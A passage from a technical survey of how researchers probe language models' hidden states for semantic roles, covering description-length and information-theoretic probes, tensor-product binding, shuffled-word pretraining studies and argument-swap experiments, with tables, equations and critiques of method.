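2. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability $q$ costs $-\log_2 q$ bits, so good predictions are cheap.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue to the end of the dataset.

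The total length is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \; \sum_{k \in \text{block } j} -\log_2 q_{j-1}(y_k \mid h_k)$$

where $S$ is the number of blocks, $h_k$ and $y_k$ are the hidden state and the label of example $k$, and $q_{j-1}$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before block $j$. If the labels follow a simple pattern, the probe finds it early and the rest of the message is short. An alternative, the *variational code*, charges for the probe's weights directly. Its length is $\text{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\big[\sum_k -\log_2 q_\theta(y_k \mid h_k)\big]$, where $q_\theta$ is the probe with weights $\theta$. Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights agreed in advance, $\beta$ is the distribution after training, and the first term measures how far training had to move the weights.

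Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech control task with a large probe. On ELMo's word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, 96.3% against 93.7%. Description length, measured with the online code, was shorter for the real labels, as expected, at 173 kilobits against 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs on that layer, the random labels had higher accuracy in eight but a shorter description length in none.

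They also applied the method to semantic roles, using the edge-probing data and, like Tenney and colleagues, a copy of ELMo with random weights above the word embeddings.

| Source of the vectors | Accuracy | Online code (kilobits) | Variational code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 81.1 | 381 | 411 |
| First layer, random weights | 84.4 | 365 | 306 |
| First layer, trained weights | 91.9 | 212 | 228 |

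The trained layer does best on all three measures, but they give different estimates of how much of its advantage over the embeddings an untrained network already provides: about 30 percent by accuracy, less than 10 percent by the online code, and more than half by the variational code. The accuracy figure fits the average that Tenney and colleagues found across their tasks. Voita and Titov stress that the two codes agree, and they do agree on the ranking, but neither reliably measures the share of role information that comes from training.

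On some tasks, probes score almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. On parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 96.3 on an untrained recurrent network and 96.6 on ELMo's second layer. Training made a larger difference on dependencies, where the scores were 79.9 for the untrained network and 89.7 for ELMo's first layer. Zhang and Bowman had shown in 2018 that the gap between trained and untrained networks on parts of speech widens when the probe gets less training data.

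This untrained-model baseline can reveal the exclusive-or problem when selectivity does not. An untrained transformer with position encodings may well preserve both a noun's position and whether "was" occurs nearby. If a probe with a hidden layer can compute roles from these two features, it will score well on the untrained model too. A higher score on the trained model is less conclusive, because that model might represent position and voice more cleanly without combining them.

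Description length does not help here. A rule that combines two bits is simple and takes few examples to learn, so its code is short.

### Should a probe be simple?

Control tasks favour simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the most powerful probe available. If probing asks how much information the hidden states $R$ contain about a label $T$, they say, the natural measure is mutual information,

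$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty left for someone who knows the hidden states. No one can compute the last term exactly, but a probe $q$ gives an upper bound on it, its average prediction loss $H_q(T \mid R)$. Therefore

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

and the better the probe, the closer the estimate. By this measure, the two bits in the exclusive-or example carry all the information there is about the role. The probe with a hidden layer gives the right answer, and the linear probe underestimates.

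A model computes its hidden states from the sentence $S$ alone, and processing can't add information, so $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$. Pimentel and colleagues also assume that no two sentences produce the same hidden states, which means one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from them. Under that assumption the two quantities are equal, and BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about who bit whom as the sentence does. In a next-word model, this holds for the sentence's hidden states taken together, not for each one. Perfect probes would therefore reveal facts about language but nothing about the model.

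Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so preferring selective probes means preferring probes that are bad at memorising, even though memory is part of knowing a language.

Their own experiments compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. BERT gave higher estimates for parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages. For grammatical relations such as subject and object, its estimates were higher in all eleven, by at most 12 percent of the total uncertainty. They call this gain small, but in English, where it was largest, BERT's use of context cut the uncertainty left by fastText by more than half, from 1.00 to 0.45 bits.

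Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reply that mutual information is the wrong target. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, because the measure puts no limit on the work of decryption. They prefer *usable information*, which counts only what a chosen family of classifiers $\mathcal{V}$ can extract:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(T \mid R)\big]$$

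In the exclusive-or example, if the cases are equally common, the usable information is zero bits for linear classifiers and one bit for networks with a hidden layer. A linear classifier minimizes its average loss by always giving each answer a probability of one half. Both figures are correct, and the choice of $\mathcal{V}$ is a hypothesis about the form in which the model holds the information.

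This seems the better way to settle the dispute for roles. The sentence itself determines who bit whom, so a probe should test whether the model has extracted that information. Success with a weak probe is better evidence that it has than success with a strong one.

A linear probe's success isn't conclusive evidence that a model encodes roles. The 2024 forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* describes experiments in which linear probes could read the exclusive-or of two unrelated features from LLaMA-2-13B, though the model had no obvious use for it. One explanation in the discussion is interference. If the same attention heads help write both features, each feature will look slightly different when the other is present, and a linear probe can detect that difference. Another participant tried a similar test on a different model and got above 90 percent accuracy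 on the separate features but at most 75 percent on their exclusive-or, which a probe can reach without computing the exclusive-or. A linear probe might therefore find a "role" that is only a side effect of position and voice.

Researchers can also test the probe on a construction absent from its training data. In "It was the child that the dog bit", the verb is active and the child comes first, so a probe that had learned the exclusive-or rule from plain actives and passives would call the child the agent. A probe that reads a role computed by the model should identify the dog as the agent. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might represent roles differently in such sentences.

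### Conditioning on a baseline

Hewitt and colleagues point out a flaw in subtracting a baseline from the model's score, as Tenney and colleagues did with word embeddings. A hidden state might encode the role only where the words leave it open, as with the chef and the painter, and lose it in the easy cases. That hidden state could score lower than the embeddings even though it contains the information the comparison is meant to detect.

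*Conditional probing* gives the probe both sources at once. With $B$ for the baseline vectors and $h$ for the hidden state, it measures

$$\text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])$$

where Perf is the probe's performance and the zeros are a placeholder of the same size. The hidden state only has to supply what the baseline lacks. For parts of speech, simple subtraction gave ELMo's two layers 0.20 and 0.16 bits, and conditional probing gave them 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent loss in the second layer was information that the word itself already supplied. In RoBERTa, information about parts of speech that the embeddings lacked also survived into much deeper layers than subtraction had suggested.

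The verb and noun embeddings are a sensible baseline for roles. Position and voice are a trickier baseline because they fully determine the role in plain actives and passives. A probe with a hidden layer would predict every role from position and voice alone, so even a perfect role representation would not improve its accuracy.

### Words the probe has met before

Removing repeated items from the test isn't enough, because a probe can still benefit from having seen just one of the words in training. Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues examined this in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (2020), using hypernymy, the relation between a general term such as "bird" and a specific one such as "robin". Their probe, a network with one hidden layer, took BERT's vectors for two words and predicted whether one was a hypernym of the other. This was true of half the pairs,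 so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

| Input to the probe | General terms seen in training | Both words new |
|---|---|---|
| BERT vectors for both words | 92.81 | 58.48 |
| Fixed word vectors for both words | 62.46 | 58.15 |
| BERT vector for the general term only | 48.36 | 47.48 |

The specific terms were new in both settings, but BERT's large advantage over fixed word vectors disappeared when the general term was also new. The last row rules out the simplest shortcut, answering yes whenever "bird" appears. More plausibly, the probe learned to recognize the vectors of birds, and those of each other category, without learning anything about the relation in general.

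Ravichander and colleagues conclude that the probe found no systematic representation of hypernymy in BERT. But their word pairs came from only nine categories, such as birds, tools and vehicles, which would make it hard for a probe to learn a general relation. The 92.81 is no evidence for a general relation, and having so few categories weakens the 58.48 as evidence that BERT lacks one.

A probe for semantic roles should be tested on nouns that never appear in its training data. If a random split puts "dog" and "child" in both the training and test sets, the probe can learn a separate rule for each noun.

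Swapped sentences also need care when the data is split into training and test sets. Commenters on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* asked why some probes scored below 50 percent. The likely reason was a small dataset in which true and false statements about each country balanced out. If most of the training statements about India happened to be true, most of the test statements were false, and a probe that had learned to label statements about India as true did worse than chance. The same would happen with "The dog bit the child" in the training set and "The child bit the dog" in the test set.

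Researchers can also test a probe on new combinations of familiar words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) splits its data so that no pair of adjacent words occurs in both training and test, though the individual words do. An equivalent test for roles would train the probe on "dog" only as an agent and "child" only as a patient, then test it with the roles reversed. This is a severe test because the probe could fit its training data perfectly by distinguishing the two words.

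### When role and entity are multiplied together

Failure on new entities doesn't have to mean that the model lacks roles. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed *tensor-product binding*, a way to store who did what in a single vector. Each entity has a filler vector $f$ and each role has a role vector $r$. To bind them, one multiplies every number in $f$ by every number in $r$, which gives the matrix $f r^\top$, and then adds up the matrices:

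$$H = f_{\text{dog}}\, r_{\text{agent}}^\top + f_{\text{child}}\, r_{\text{patient}}^\top$$

Swapping dog and child changes $H$ by $(f_{\text{dog}} - f_{\text{child}})(r_{\text{agent}} - r_{\text{patient}})^\top$, up to sign, so the two events stay distinct. Multiplying $H$ by a vector $u$ with $r_{\text{agent}} \cdot u = 1$ and $r_{\text{patient}} \cdot u = 0$ gives $f_{\text{dog}}$, the agent. This step is linear, so a linear probe can identify the agent.

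There is some evidence that current models work roughly like this. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They fitted a tensor-product formula to the hidden state at the full stop in Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, and it explained over 60 percent of the variance in each model. Linear probes derived from the formula identified the subject, verb and object about as well as probes trained in the usual way. But the subject of these sentences is always the first noun, so the "roles" in the formula could be positions in the sentence.

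Most role probes do the reverse and predict the role of a given noun. A linear probe can go badly wrong at this task. Let $r_{\text{agent}} = (1, 0)$ and $r_{\text{patient}} = (0, 1)$. The noun's hidden state is then a two-by-two matrix with the filler in the left column for an agent and in the right column for a patient. Suppose $f_{\text{dog}} = (1, 0)$ and a linear probe is trained only on examples of "dog". The bottom row is always zero, so the probe learns to subtract the top right number from the top left one and predict "agent" if the result is positive.

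| Entity | Filler vector | Score as agent | Score as patient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | always right |
| child | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | no information |
| wolf | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 0.6 | always wrong |

The probe fails on two of the three entities even though the roles of all three are perfectly encoded. In general, changing an entity's role from patient to agent changes a linear probe's preference for "agent" over "patient" by $f \cdot g$, where $g$ is a vector that depends on the probe's weights. Training makes this product positive for the entities in the training set but doesn't constrain it for others. A *quadratic* probe can also multiply the numbers in a hidden state with each other. It could add up the squares of the numbers in the left column and subtract the squares of those in the right one, which gives a positive result for any agent and a negative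 one for any patient. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues therefore checked their linear role probes against quadratic ones in *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026).

If the model instead adds the entity and role vectors, $h = f + r$, the problem disappears, because changing the role always shifts the hidden state by $r_{\text{agent}} - r_{\text{patient}}$. A linear probe trained on dogs then also works for wolves. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) finds this additive pattern in how models combine entities' names with their places in a relational structure. Addition works when each entity has its own hidden state, but it would fail in a single vector for the whole sentence, because $f_{\text{dog}} + r_{\text{agent}} + f_{\text{child}} + r_{\text{patient}}$ stays the same when the dog and the child swap roles.

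A successful linear probe also does not rule out that the model binds roles to fillers by multiplying their vectors. If all filler vectors share a component, the product of that component and the role vector is the same for every entity, so a linear probe can read the role from it. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) studied a model trained on the board game Othello, from which linear probes can decode the board state. They found that the model's board representation has a tensor-product structure of squares and colours, and they could recover the linear probes from that structure.

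### What a role probe has to control for

- Every noun should occur equally often as agent and patient of the same verbs, so that the words alone predict nothing.
- Role should vary independently of position and construction. Dawlah and colleagues build families of four sentences that put each entity in both roles and both positions, and use actives and passives, clefts, relative clauses and datives.
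- The test should include nouns and verbs that the probe has never met. Dawlah and colleagues hold out all sentences about one pair of entities at a time.
- A sentence and its swapped version belong on the same side of the split between training and test data.
- At least one construction should appear only in the test, to expose rules that the probe has put together from position and voice.
- Control labels should follow the suspected shortcut, whether that is the word, its position or a combination of position and voice.
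- The same probe should also run on an untrained copy of the model, with its position encodings in place.
- Researchers should report a linear probe alongside a quadratic probe or a small network. If only the more powerful probe succeeds, the role may be bound to the entity by multiplication, or the probe may have computed it.
- A comparison between part of a hidden state and the whole needs a random part of the same size as a baseline, since more dimensions give a probe more to work with.
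- Results should hold across random seeds and probe settings. In Voita and Titov's part-of-speech experiments, changing the seed was enough to reverse the order of ELMo's two upper layers by accuracy.

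## Tests with swapped arguments and scrambled words

In 2021, several research groups reported that language models did almost as well on standard tests of understanding when the words of a sentence were in random order. This seemed to conflict with the high scores of role probes, because English relies on word order to mark who acted on whom. If a model hardly needs word order, it is unclear why its hidden states would distinguish "The dog bit the child" from "The child bit the dog". Later studies largely resolved the conflict by testing sentences in which the words alone suggest the wrong answer.

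### Models that tolerate scrambled sentences

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pretrained copies of RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words within each sentence so that none stayed in its place. They then *fine-tuned* each copy, meaning they trained it further, without freezing its weights, on labelled examples of one task. These examples kept their normal word order. Most of the tasks came from GLUE, a standard collection of English-language tests. They also used PAWS, where the task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing and many pairs differ only by swapped words.

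| Pretraining | QNLI (does this text answer the question?) | MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural order | 92.45 | 86.08 | 94.49 |
| Shuffled, keeping runs of four words | 91.65 | 83.79 | 94.26 |
| Shuffled word by word | 89.05 | 82.64 | 89.69 |
| Natural order, no position vectors | 77.59 | 63.35 | 57.22 |
| Words drawn at random from the whole corpus | 66.94 | 71.93 | 58.59 |

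Word-by-word shuffling lowered scores by only 3.3 points on average across the tasks scored by accuracy. Sinha and colleagues concluded that pretraining helps mostly because models learn which words tend to occur together.

The models could still have learned about word order during fine-tuning. To check, Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning examples too and tested on normal sentences. Accuracy barely fell on QNLI and a test of duplicate questions, but fell noticeably on the other tasks, with PAWS among the worst affected. So some tasks need little information about word order, and for the rest the models learn much of what they need in fine-tuning. The model without position vectors can't learn word order even then, because it can't distinguish a sentence from its swapped version, which explains its poor score on PAWS.

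In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) shuffled the words only in the test sentences, not in the training data. They used examples that a model had classified correctly before shuffling, with equal numbers of both labels. On five of six yes-or-no tasks, 75 to 90 percent of the predictions were still correct after shuffling. On the sixth, which tests whether sentences are grammatical, accuracy dropped to about 51 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so shuffling mattered more on the other five tasks than their scores suggest. On the most sensitive of those five, accuracy fell from 100 to 75.69 percent, about half the distance to chance.

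Pham and colleagues also ran a version closer to an argument swap, in which they exchanged two random nouns, turning "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" On the test of duplicate questions, 86.90 percent of the predictions still matched the original labels. Half of these pairs were duplicates, so even if every non-duplicate kept its label, the models must still have labelled at least about 74 percent of the duplicates as duplicates. Some swaps don't change the meaning, as in "cats and dogs", but many of these predictions were presumably wrong. On film reviews, 97.78 percent of the predictions still matched, which is less surprising because swapping two nouns seldom turns praise into criticism.

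Hessel and Schofield (2021), in *How effective is BERT without word ordering?*, shuffled the words in both the fine-tuning and test data. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.6 to 86.2 on QNLI and from 84.2 to 79.8 on MNLI. On diagnostic items about predicate-argument structure, the category closest to who did what to whom, its score went from 39.2 to 39.1, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. Word order didn't help the fine-tuned model on these items, but its score was low even with the words in order.

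They also compared the hidden states that BERT, before fine-tuning, produced for intact and shuffled sentences. At every layer, they could match a word's vector to the vector of the same word in the shuffled sentence far more often than chance, though the later layers were more sensitive to order. This shows that the vector for "dog" stays similar after shuffling, but it is weak evidence about roles, which might account for only a small part of each vector, as Denning and colleagues' comparisons of whole sentences also suggest.

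Models tolerate scrambled words partly because the words of a sentence often allow only one sensible order. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) describes a search for the order to which a pretrained language model assigns the highest probability. Classifiers given these reconstructed sentences instead of shuffled ones lost little or no performance on GLUE. But Sinha and colleagues point out that syntax concerns the actual order, not the most likely one.

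### How order gets into shuffled text

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied that models pretrained on shuffled text still encode some information about word order. They froze Sinha and colleagues' models, ran normal sentences through them and trained linear probes on the final layer. One probe was trained to predict which of two words came first. Another was trained to predict a word's position in the sentence, with no word appearing in both its training and test data. In the last column of the table, 1 would be a perfect prediction.

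| Model | Which word came first (accuracy) | Position ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural order | 80.40 | 0.68 |
| Shuffled word by word | 71.82 | 0.60 |
| No position vectors | 50.22 | 0.03 |

A model can learn about position from shuffled text because shuffling leaves some of the original order intact. Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens. If the tokenizer splits "chambermaid" into "chamber" and "maid", the two pieces stay together and in the right order. Attending to the neighbouring position therefore helps the model predict a masked piece, and some attention heads in the model trained on shuffled text did favour adjacent tokens, even in the lowest layer. Short sentences also have so few possible arrangements that neighbouring words from the original often end up side by side again.

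Some order information survived even when Ravishankar and colleagues shuffled the text after splitting it into tokens. They suspected that sentence length was the source, since some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones. To test this, they trained small models on randomly drawn words. The position vectors showed a pattern only when short and long sentences had different word frequencies.

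A model can learn from these traces which positions are close together, but not that English subjects usually come before their verbs. The traces help explain why the shuffled models could learn order-dependent tasks in fine-tuning, since the models already had usable position vectors. But the two probes tested only for position, so they don't show whether the models encode roles.

Ravishankar and colleagues' other experiments bear more directly on roles. They fine-tuned the models on harder tasks, including WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to. Finding the referent of "he" in a sentence like "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him" requires knowing who explained the theory to whom. WinoGrande was also filtered to remove examples that word associations could solve. The ordinary model scored 62.9, the shuffled one 55.7 and the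 one without position vectors 52.7, where guessing gives 50. On an older set of such sentences, the ordinary model scored 73.5, while the shuffled model scored 62.9, no better than the 63.1 of the model without position vectors. Fine-tuning on normal sentences evidently didn't make up for the shuffled pretraining on these tasks. But on two other tasks, shuffled pretraining lowered scores by less than two points on average.

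### Grammatical structure after shuffled pretraining

The shuffled models also did surprisingly well on probes for grammar. Sinha and colleagues trained probes to recover the grammatical links between words, such as that between a verb and its subject. A probe built from a small neural network recovered 80.4 percent of the links from the ordinary model and 69.3 percent from the shuffled one, but it also recovered 74.2 percent from the model pretrained on randomly drawn words, which can't have learned any English grammar. So much of the score must come from the probe itself, which worked much like a parser.

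Sinha and colleagues got a different result when they tested the models without a trained probe. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the singular and plural forms of a verb separated from its subject by another noun. The ordinary model preferred the correct form 91.2 percent of the time and the shuffled one 59.0 percent, close to chance. The model pretrained on shuffled runs of four words scored only 66.9 percent, though it had nearly matched the ordinary model on the grammar probe with 78.0 percent. The gap between the models disappeared on a second set of sentences with nonsensical word choices, where the ordinary model scored only 68.7 percent.

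Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs*, found a much larger drop with a *structural probe*. This probe is a single linear map $B$. Training adjusts it so that the squared distance between two mapped hidden states approximates the number of grammatical links that separate the words:

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \approx d_{\text{tree}}(i, j)$$

The predicted structure is the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. The probe recovered 81.5 percent of the correct links from BERT and 77.6 percent from GPT-2. It recovered at most 9.3 percent from any layer of the RoBERTa model pretrained on shuffled words.

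Guessing would achieve about the same. A tree over $n$ words contains $n - 1$ of the $n(n-1)/2$ possible links, so a randomly chosen tree contains any particular link with probability $2/n$, or 9.1 percent in a sentence of 22 words. The link between a passive verb and its auxiliary, as in "was bitten", was among the easiest to recover from BERT but among the hardest from the shuffled model. This link matters for roles because the passive reverses the usual order of agent and patient.

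The two grammar probes give very different results for the same shuffled model, at least partly because a linear map can do less of the parsing itself than a neural network can. But the 9.3 percent figure may be too low. Ravishankar and colleagues, using a different probe, found that the shuffled model was closest to the ordinary one on links between adjacent words, so some of these links should be recoverable. Vigneaux and colleagues also trained only one probe per layer and didn't check how stable the results were across training runs.

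### When the words already give the answer

People, like probes, can often tell roles from the words alone. In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) asked English and Russian speakers to guess which of two nouns was the subject of a simple clause and which was the object, without seeing the word order. The participants generally guessed correctly.

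In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) therefore calculated a separate score for nouns whose role is not the one their meaning suggests. They trained probes on sentences from Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated texts, to distinguish subjects from objects in clauses that have both. The training data contained 864 subject nouns and 864 object nouns. They trained a new probe, a network with one hidden layer of 64 units, for each layer of BERT-base and of the smallest GPT-2.

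They trained one more probe on the models' word embeddings, before any position information was added, and used it to sort the test nouns. They called a noun *prototypical* if its role in the sentence, subject or object, matched the one this probe predicted, and *non-prototypical* if it didn't. "Chef" would probably be prototypical in "The chef chopped the onion" and non-prototypical in "The onion chopped the chef".

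For prototypical nouns, accuracy was high from the first layer to the last. For non-prototypical nouns, the probes on the early layers mostly predicted the word's usual role, which was wrong. Accuracy on these nouns rose gradually through the first half of BERT, and the probes became reliable only after the middle layers. Accuracy followed a similar pattern across GPT-2's layers.

An average over ordinary sentences hides this rise because prototypical nouns are much more common. Suppose, to take made-up numbers, that 85 percent of nouns are prototypical and the probe gets 95 percent of them right at every layer. If its accuracy on the remaining 15 percent climbs from 20 to 80 percent, the average increases only from 84 to 93:

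$$0.85 \times 95 + 0.15 \times 20 = 83.75 \qquad 0.85 \times 95 + 0.15 \times 80 = 92.75$$

From the average alone, a researcher would conclude that grammatical role is available almost from the start and that context adds little. The split curves also support Tenney and colleagues' suspicion that shallow shortcuts explain much of the early success of role probes.

Accuracy on non-prototypical nouns starts low partly because they are defined as the nouns the word-embedding probe gets wrong. A second probe with different random errors would do somewhat better on them even if the hidden states contained nothing new. But this effect couldn't raise accuracy well above 50 percent, so the high accuracy in the later layers must come from the context.

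The effect of context could still come from the other words in the sentence rather than from its syntax. In "The onion made the chef cry", the verb "cry" suggests who was affected, even though "onion" is an unlikely subject. To test whether syntax was responsible, Papadimitriou and colleagues had to change the roles while keeping all the words the same.

### The onion chopped the chef

They searched the annotated sentences for verbs whose subject and object were nouns, either both singular or both plural. They excluded nouns that belonged to compounds or full names, then automatically swapped the two nouns in each remaining pair. The results include "A hand raises her girl" and a sentence containing "the inches become a few plants tall".

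In the higher layers of both models, the probes from the first experiment, trained only on unmodified sentences, classified nouns in the original and the swapped sentences with high accuracy. BERT's representation of the same noun thus resembled that of an object in one sentence and that of a subject in the other. The order-blind model in Sinha and colleagues' study could not pass this test, and a probe that had memorised each noun's usual role would get every swapped noun wrong.

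Other researchers have tried to remove the influence of vocabulary by using invented words or random real ones. The words in the resulting sentences would hardly ever occur together, which may cause a model to make errors for reasons unrelated to roles. Swapping arguments avoids this problem, although the new sentence can still be very odd.

The probes might have relied on word position, since subjects tend to come earlier than objects. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this by scrambling sentences so that no word moved more than two places, which kept each word near its original position but broke up the grammatical structure. They then trained and tested new probes on the scrambled sentences. Accuracy stayed high for prototypical nouns but fell close to chance for non-prototypical ones, so approximate position was not enough to tell whether those nouns were subjects or objects.

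In short clauses, this control may destroy the cue it is supposed to preserve, because scrambling can reverse the subject and object whenever they are at most three places apart. For example, "The onion chopped the chef" can become "the chopped chef onion the", which puts the chef before the onion even though no word has moved more than two places. The models also learned from normal text, so they may process scrambled sentences badly.

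The control also does not exclude a rule such as "nouns just before a verb are subjects". This rule is most of what is needed to identify subjects in plain English clauses, and following it counts as sensitivity to syntax. But if the hidden states encoded only the noun's position relative to the verb, a probe with 64 hidden units could apply the rule itself.

The causal mask further limits what the GPT-2 result shows. At "onion" in "The onion chopped the chef", GPT-2's hidden state can at most reflect that a noun at the start of a clause is likely to be a subject. At "chef", the preceding verb makes an object likely. The probe can therefore separate the two nouns even if no GPT-2 hidden state links both of them to the event. BERT has no such mask, so its result could more plausibly reflect hidden states that do.

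### Subjects across languages

Languages differ in what they treat as a subject. In English, "the lawyer" is the subject of both "The lawyer chased the dog" and "The lawyer laughed". Basque, an *ergative* language, gives the lawyer who laughs the same case ending as the dog being chased. Hindi and Urdu do this in some constructions. *Deep Subjecthood* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues, 2021) used this difference to study multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on text in many languages.

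For each of 24 languages, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained probes, again with 64 hidden units, on 1,012 subjects and 1,012 objects of verbs that had both. The probes were most accurate on layers 7 to 10, where they scored above 90 percent for most languages. The researchers then applied them to subjects of verbs without an object, such as "laughed". The probes mostly classified these as subjects, but less often in Basque, Hindi and Urdu than in the other languages.

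Case endings could explain this result, because a probe that had learned to associate a Basque case ending with objects would also classify the subject of a verb like "laughed" as an object. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore tested each probe on the other languages, where the endings are different. At layer 10, accuracy in distinguishing subjects from objects averaged 82.61 percent across all pairs of languages, without further training. Probes trained on Basque, Hindi or Urdu were more likely to label the subjects of verbs like "laughed" as objects in other languages. This effect was fairly small, and the evidence comes from only three training languages.

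The prototypicality confound affects the transfer between languages too. In many languages, nouns for people are subjects more often than nouns for things, so a probe that had learned only to recognise nouns for people could do fairly well across languages. The 82.61 percent is an average over all nouns and doesn't separate out those in unexpected roles. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that, in languages with annotation for animacy, being animate raised a noun's probability of being classified as a subject by about 16 percentage points, even among nouns with the same grammatical role.

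Their results for passives bear most directly on semantic roles. In "The lawyer was chased by a cat", the lawyer is the subject but also the patient. A probe that had learned to distinguish grammatical roles should classify the lawyer as a subject, while one that had learned to distinguish agents from patients should classify the lawyer as an object. The probes' outputs for passive subjects were spread between the two classes, even at layers where the probes separated ordinary subjects from objects well. Papadimitriou and colleagues take this to mean that multilingual BERT's representation of subjects depends partly on meaning. That is plausible, but the probes' training data contained no passives. The outputs may have been spread out because passive subjects resemble ordinary subjects in some ways and objects in others, and nothing in the training determined which resemblance should count.

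### Whether a noun looks more like an agent as a subject

Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (2023), in *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*, asked whether BERT represents the same noun as more agent-like when it is a subject. They trained a small network to predict people's ratings of words, rather than training on subjects and objects. The ratings covered 535 words and 65 features, such as "Human", "Body" and "Biomotion" (moving like a living thing). For each word, they collected BERT's hidden states from up to 200 occurrences and grouped them into five clusters, which the network used to predict the word's ratings.

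They applied this network to individual nouns in 486 of the sentence pairs from the swapping experiment. One pair is "Finally a chambermaid stuck her head around the corner" and "Finally a head stuck her chambermaid around the corner". Nouns that moved from object to subject position scored higher on features such as Biomotion, and nouns that moved the other way scored lower. Kako found a similar effect in people in a 2006 experiment, where participants rated the "rom" in "The rom mecked the zarg" as more animate than the "zarg", although both words are invented.

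Chronis and colleagues next tried to predict from the 65 features whether a noun was a subject or an object. Their predictions were correct for 80 percent of nouns in natural sentences and 73 percent in swapped ones. Guessing from a noun's usual role should do worse than chance on the swapped sentences, so the features must reflect context. But the lower score suggests that the usual role also had some influence. A separate classifier could tell whether a noun came from a natural or a swapped sentence 70 percent of the time for subjects and 71 percent for objects.

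The probe may have learned to treat signs of subjecthood as signs of animacy, which would explain the result for the swapped sentence more simply than BERT representing the head as something more alive. Words for people and animals are often subjects, so their clusters of hidden states would contain a trace of that grammatical role. If the probe used this trace to predict ratings for "Human", it would give a higher rating to any noun in subject position. Chronis and colleagues acknowledge that with a method like theirs, one can't be certain which effects come from the model and which from the probe.

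### Why a subject isn't always an agent

Sentences with swapped nouns provide good evidence that BERT's hidden states reflect syntax and not just vocabulary, but weaker evidence about semantic roles, because swapping the nouns of an active sentence changes several things at once. The table compares three sentences with "The chef chopped the onion" and shows what changes for "chef" in each.

| Sentence | Order of the nouns | Grammatical role of "chef" | Semantic role of "chef" |
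|---|---|---|---|
| The onion chopped the chef | changes | changes | changes |
| The onion was chopped by the chef | changes | changes | stays the same |
| The chef was chopped by the onion | stays the same | stays the same | changes |

Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald's swaps are like the one in the first row, where probes for subjects, agents and first nouns would all give the same answers. The other two rows separate agents from subjects. The third row is the stricter test of semantic role, because the chef is the first noun and the subject in both sentences, and only the verb's form and the word "by" show that the chef is now the one who gets chopped.

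The labels in these studies are also grammatical. Many subjects in ordinary text don't act on anything. An approach that "shows" something is not an agent in any useful sense, and neither are inches that "become" plants. Since the training data labels these nouns as subjects, a probe that responded only to agents would lose accuracy. The scores therefore don't measure how well a probe could identify agents from the same hidden states.

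A successful probe also does not show how much the distinction affects a model's predictions. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024) reports that models responded less to swapped arguments than to a changed verb, even though their attention patterns suggested they represented the roles accurately.

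## Similarity between whole-sentence representations

A probe learns to pick out one property of a hidden state and ignore the rest, so its accuracy is a poor measure of how much of the hidden state that property accounts for. Other studies measure this more directly by representing each sentence as a single vector and checking which sentences lie close together. If roles affected these vectors as much as they affect people's judgments of similarity, "The dog bit the child" would be closer to "The child was bitten by the dog" than to "The child bit the dog".

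### Comparing distances

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the directions of two vectors and not on their lengths:

$$\cos(h_1, h_2) = \frac{h_1 \cdot h_2}{\lVert h_1 \rVert \, \lVert h_2 \rVert}$$

*Representational similarity analysis*, a method from neuroscience, compares whole patterns of similarities:

1. Run $n$ sentences through the model and save one vector for each.
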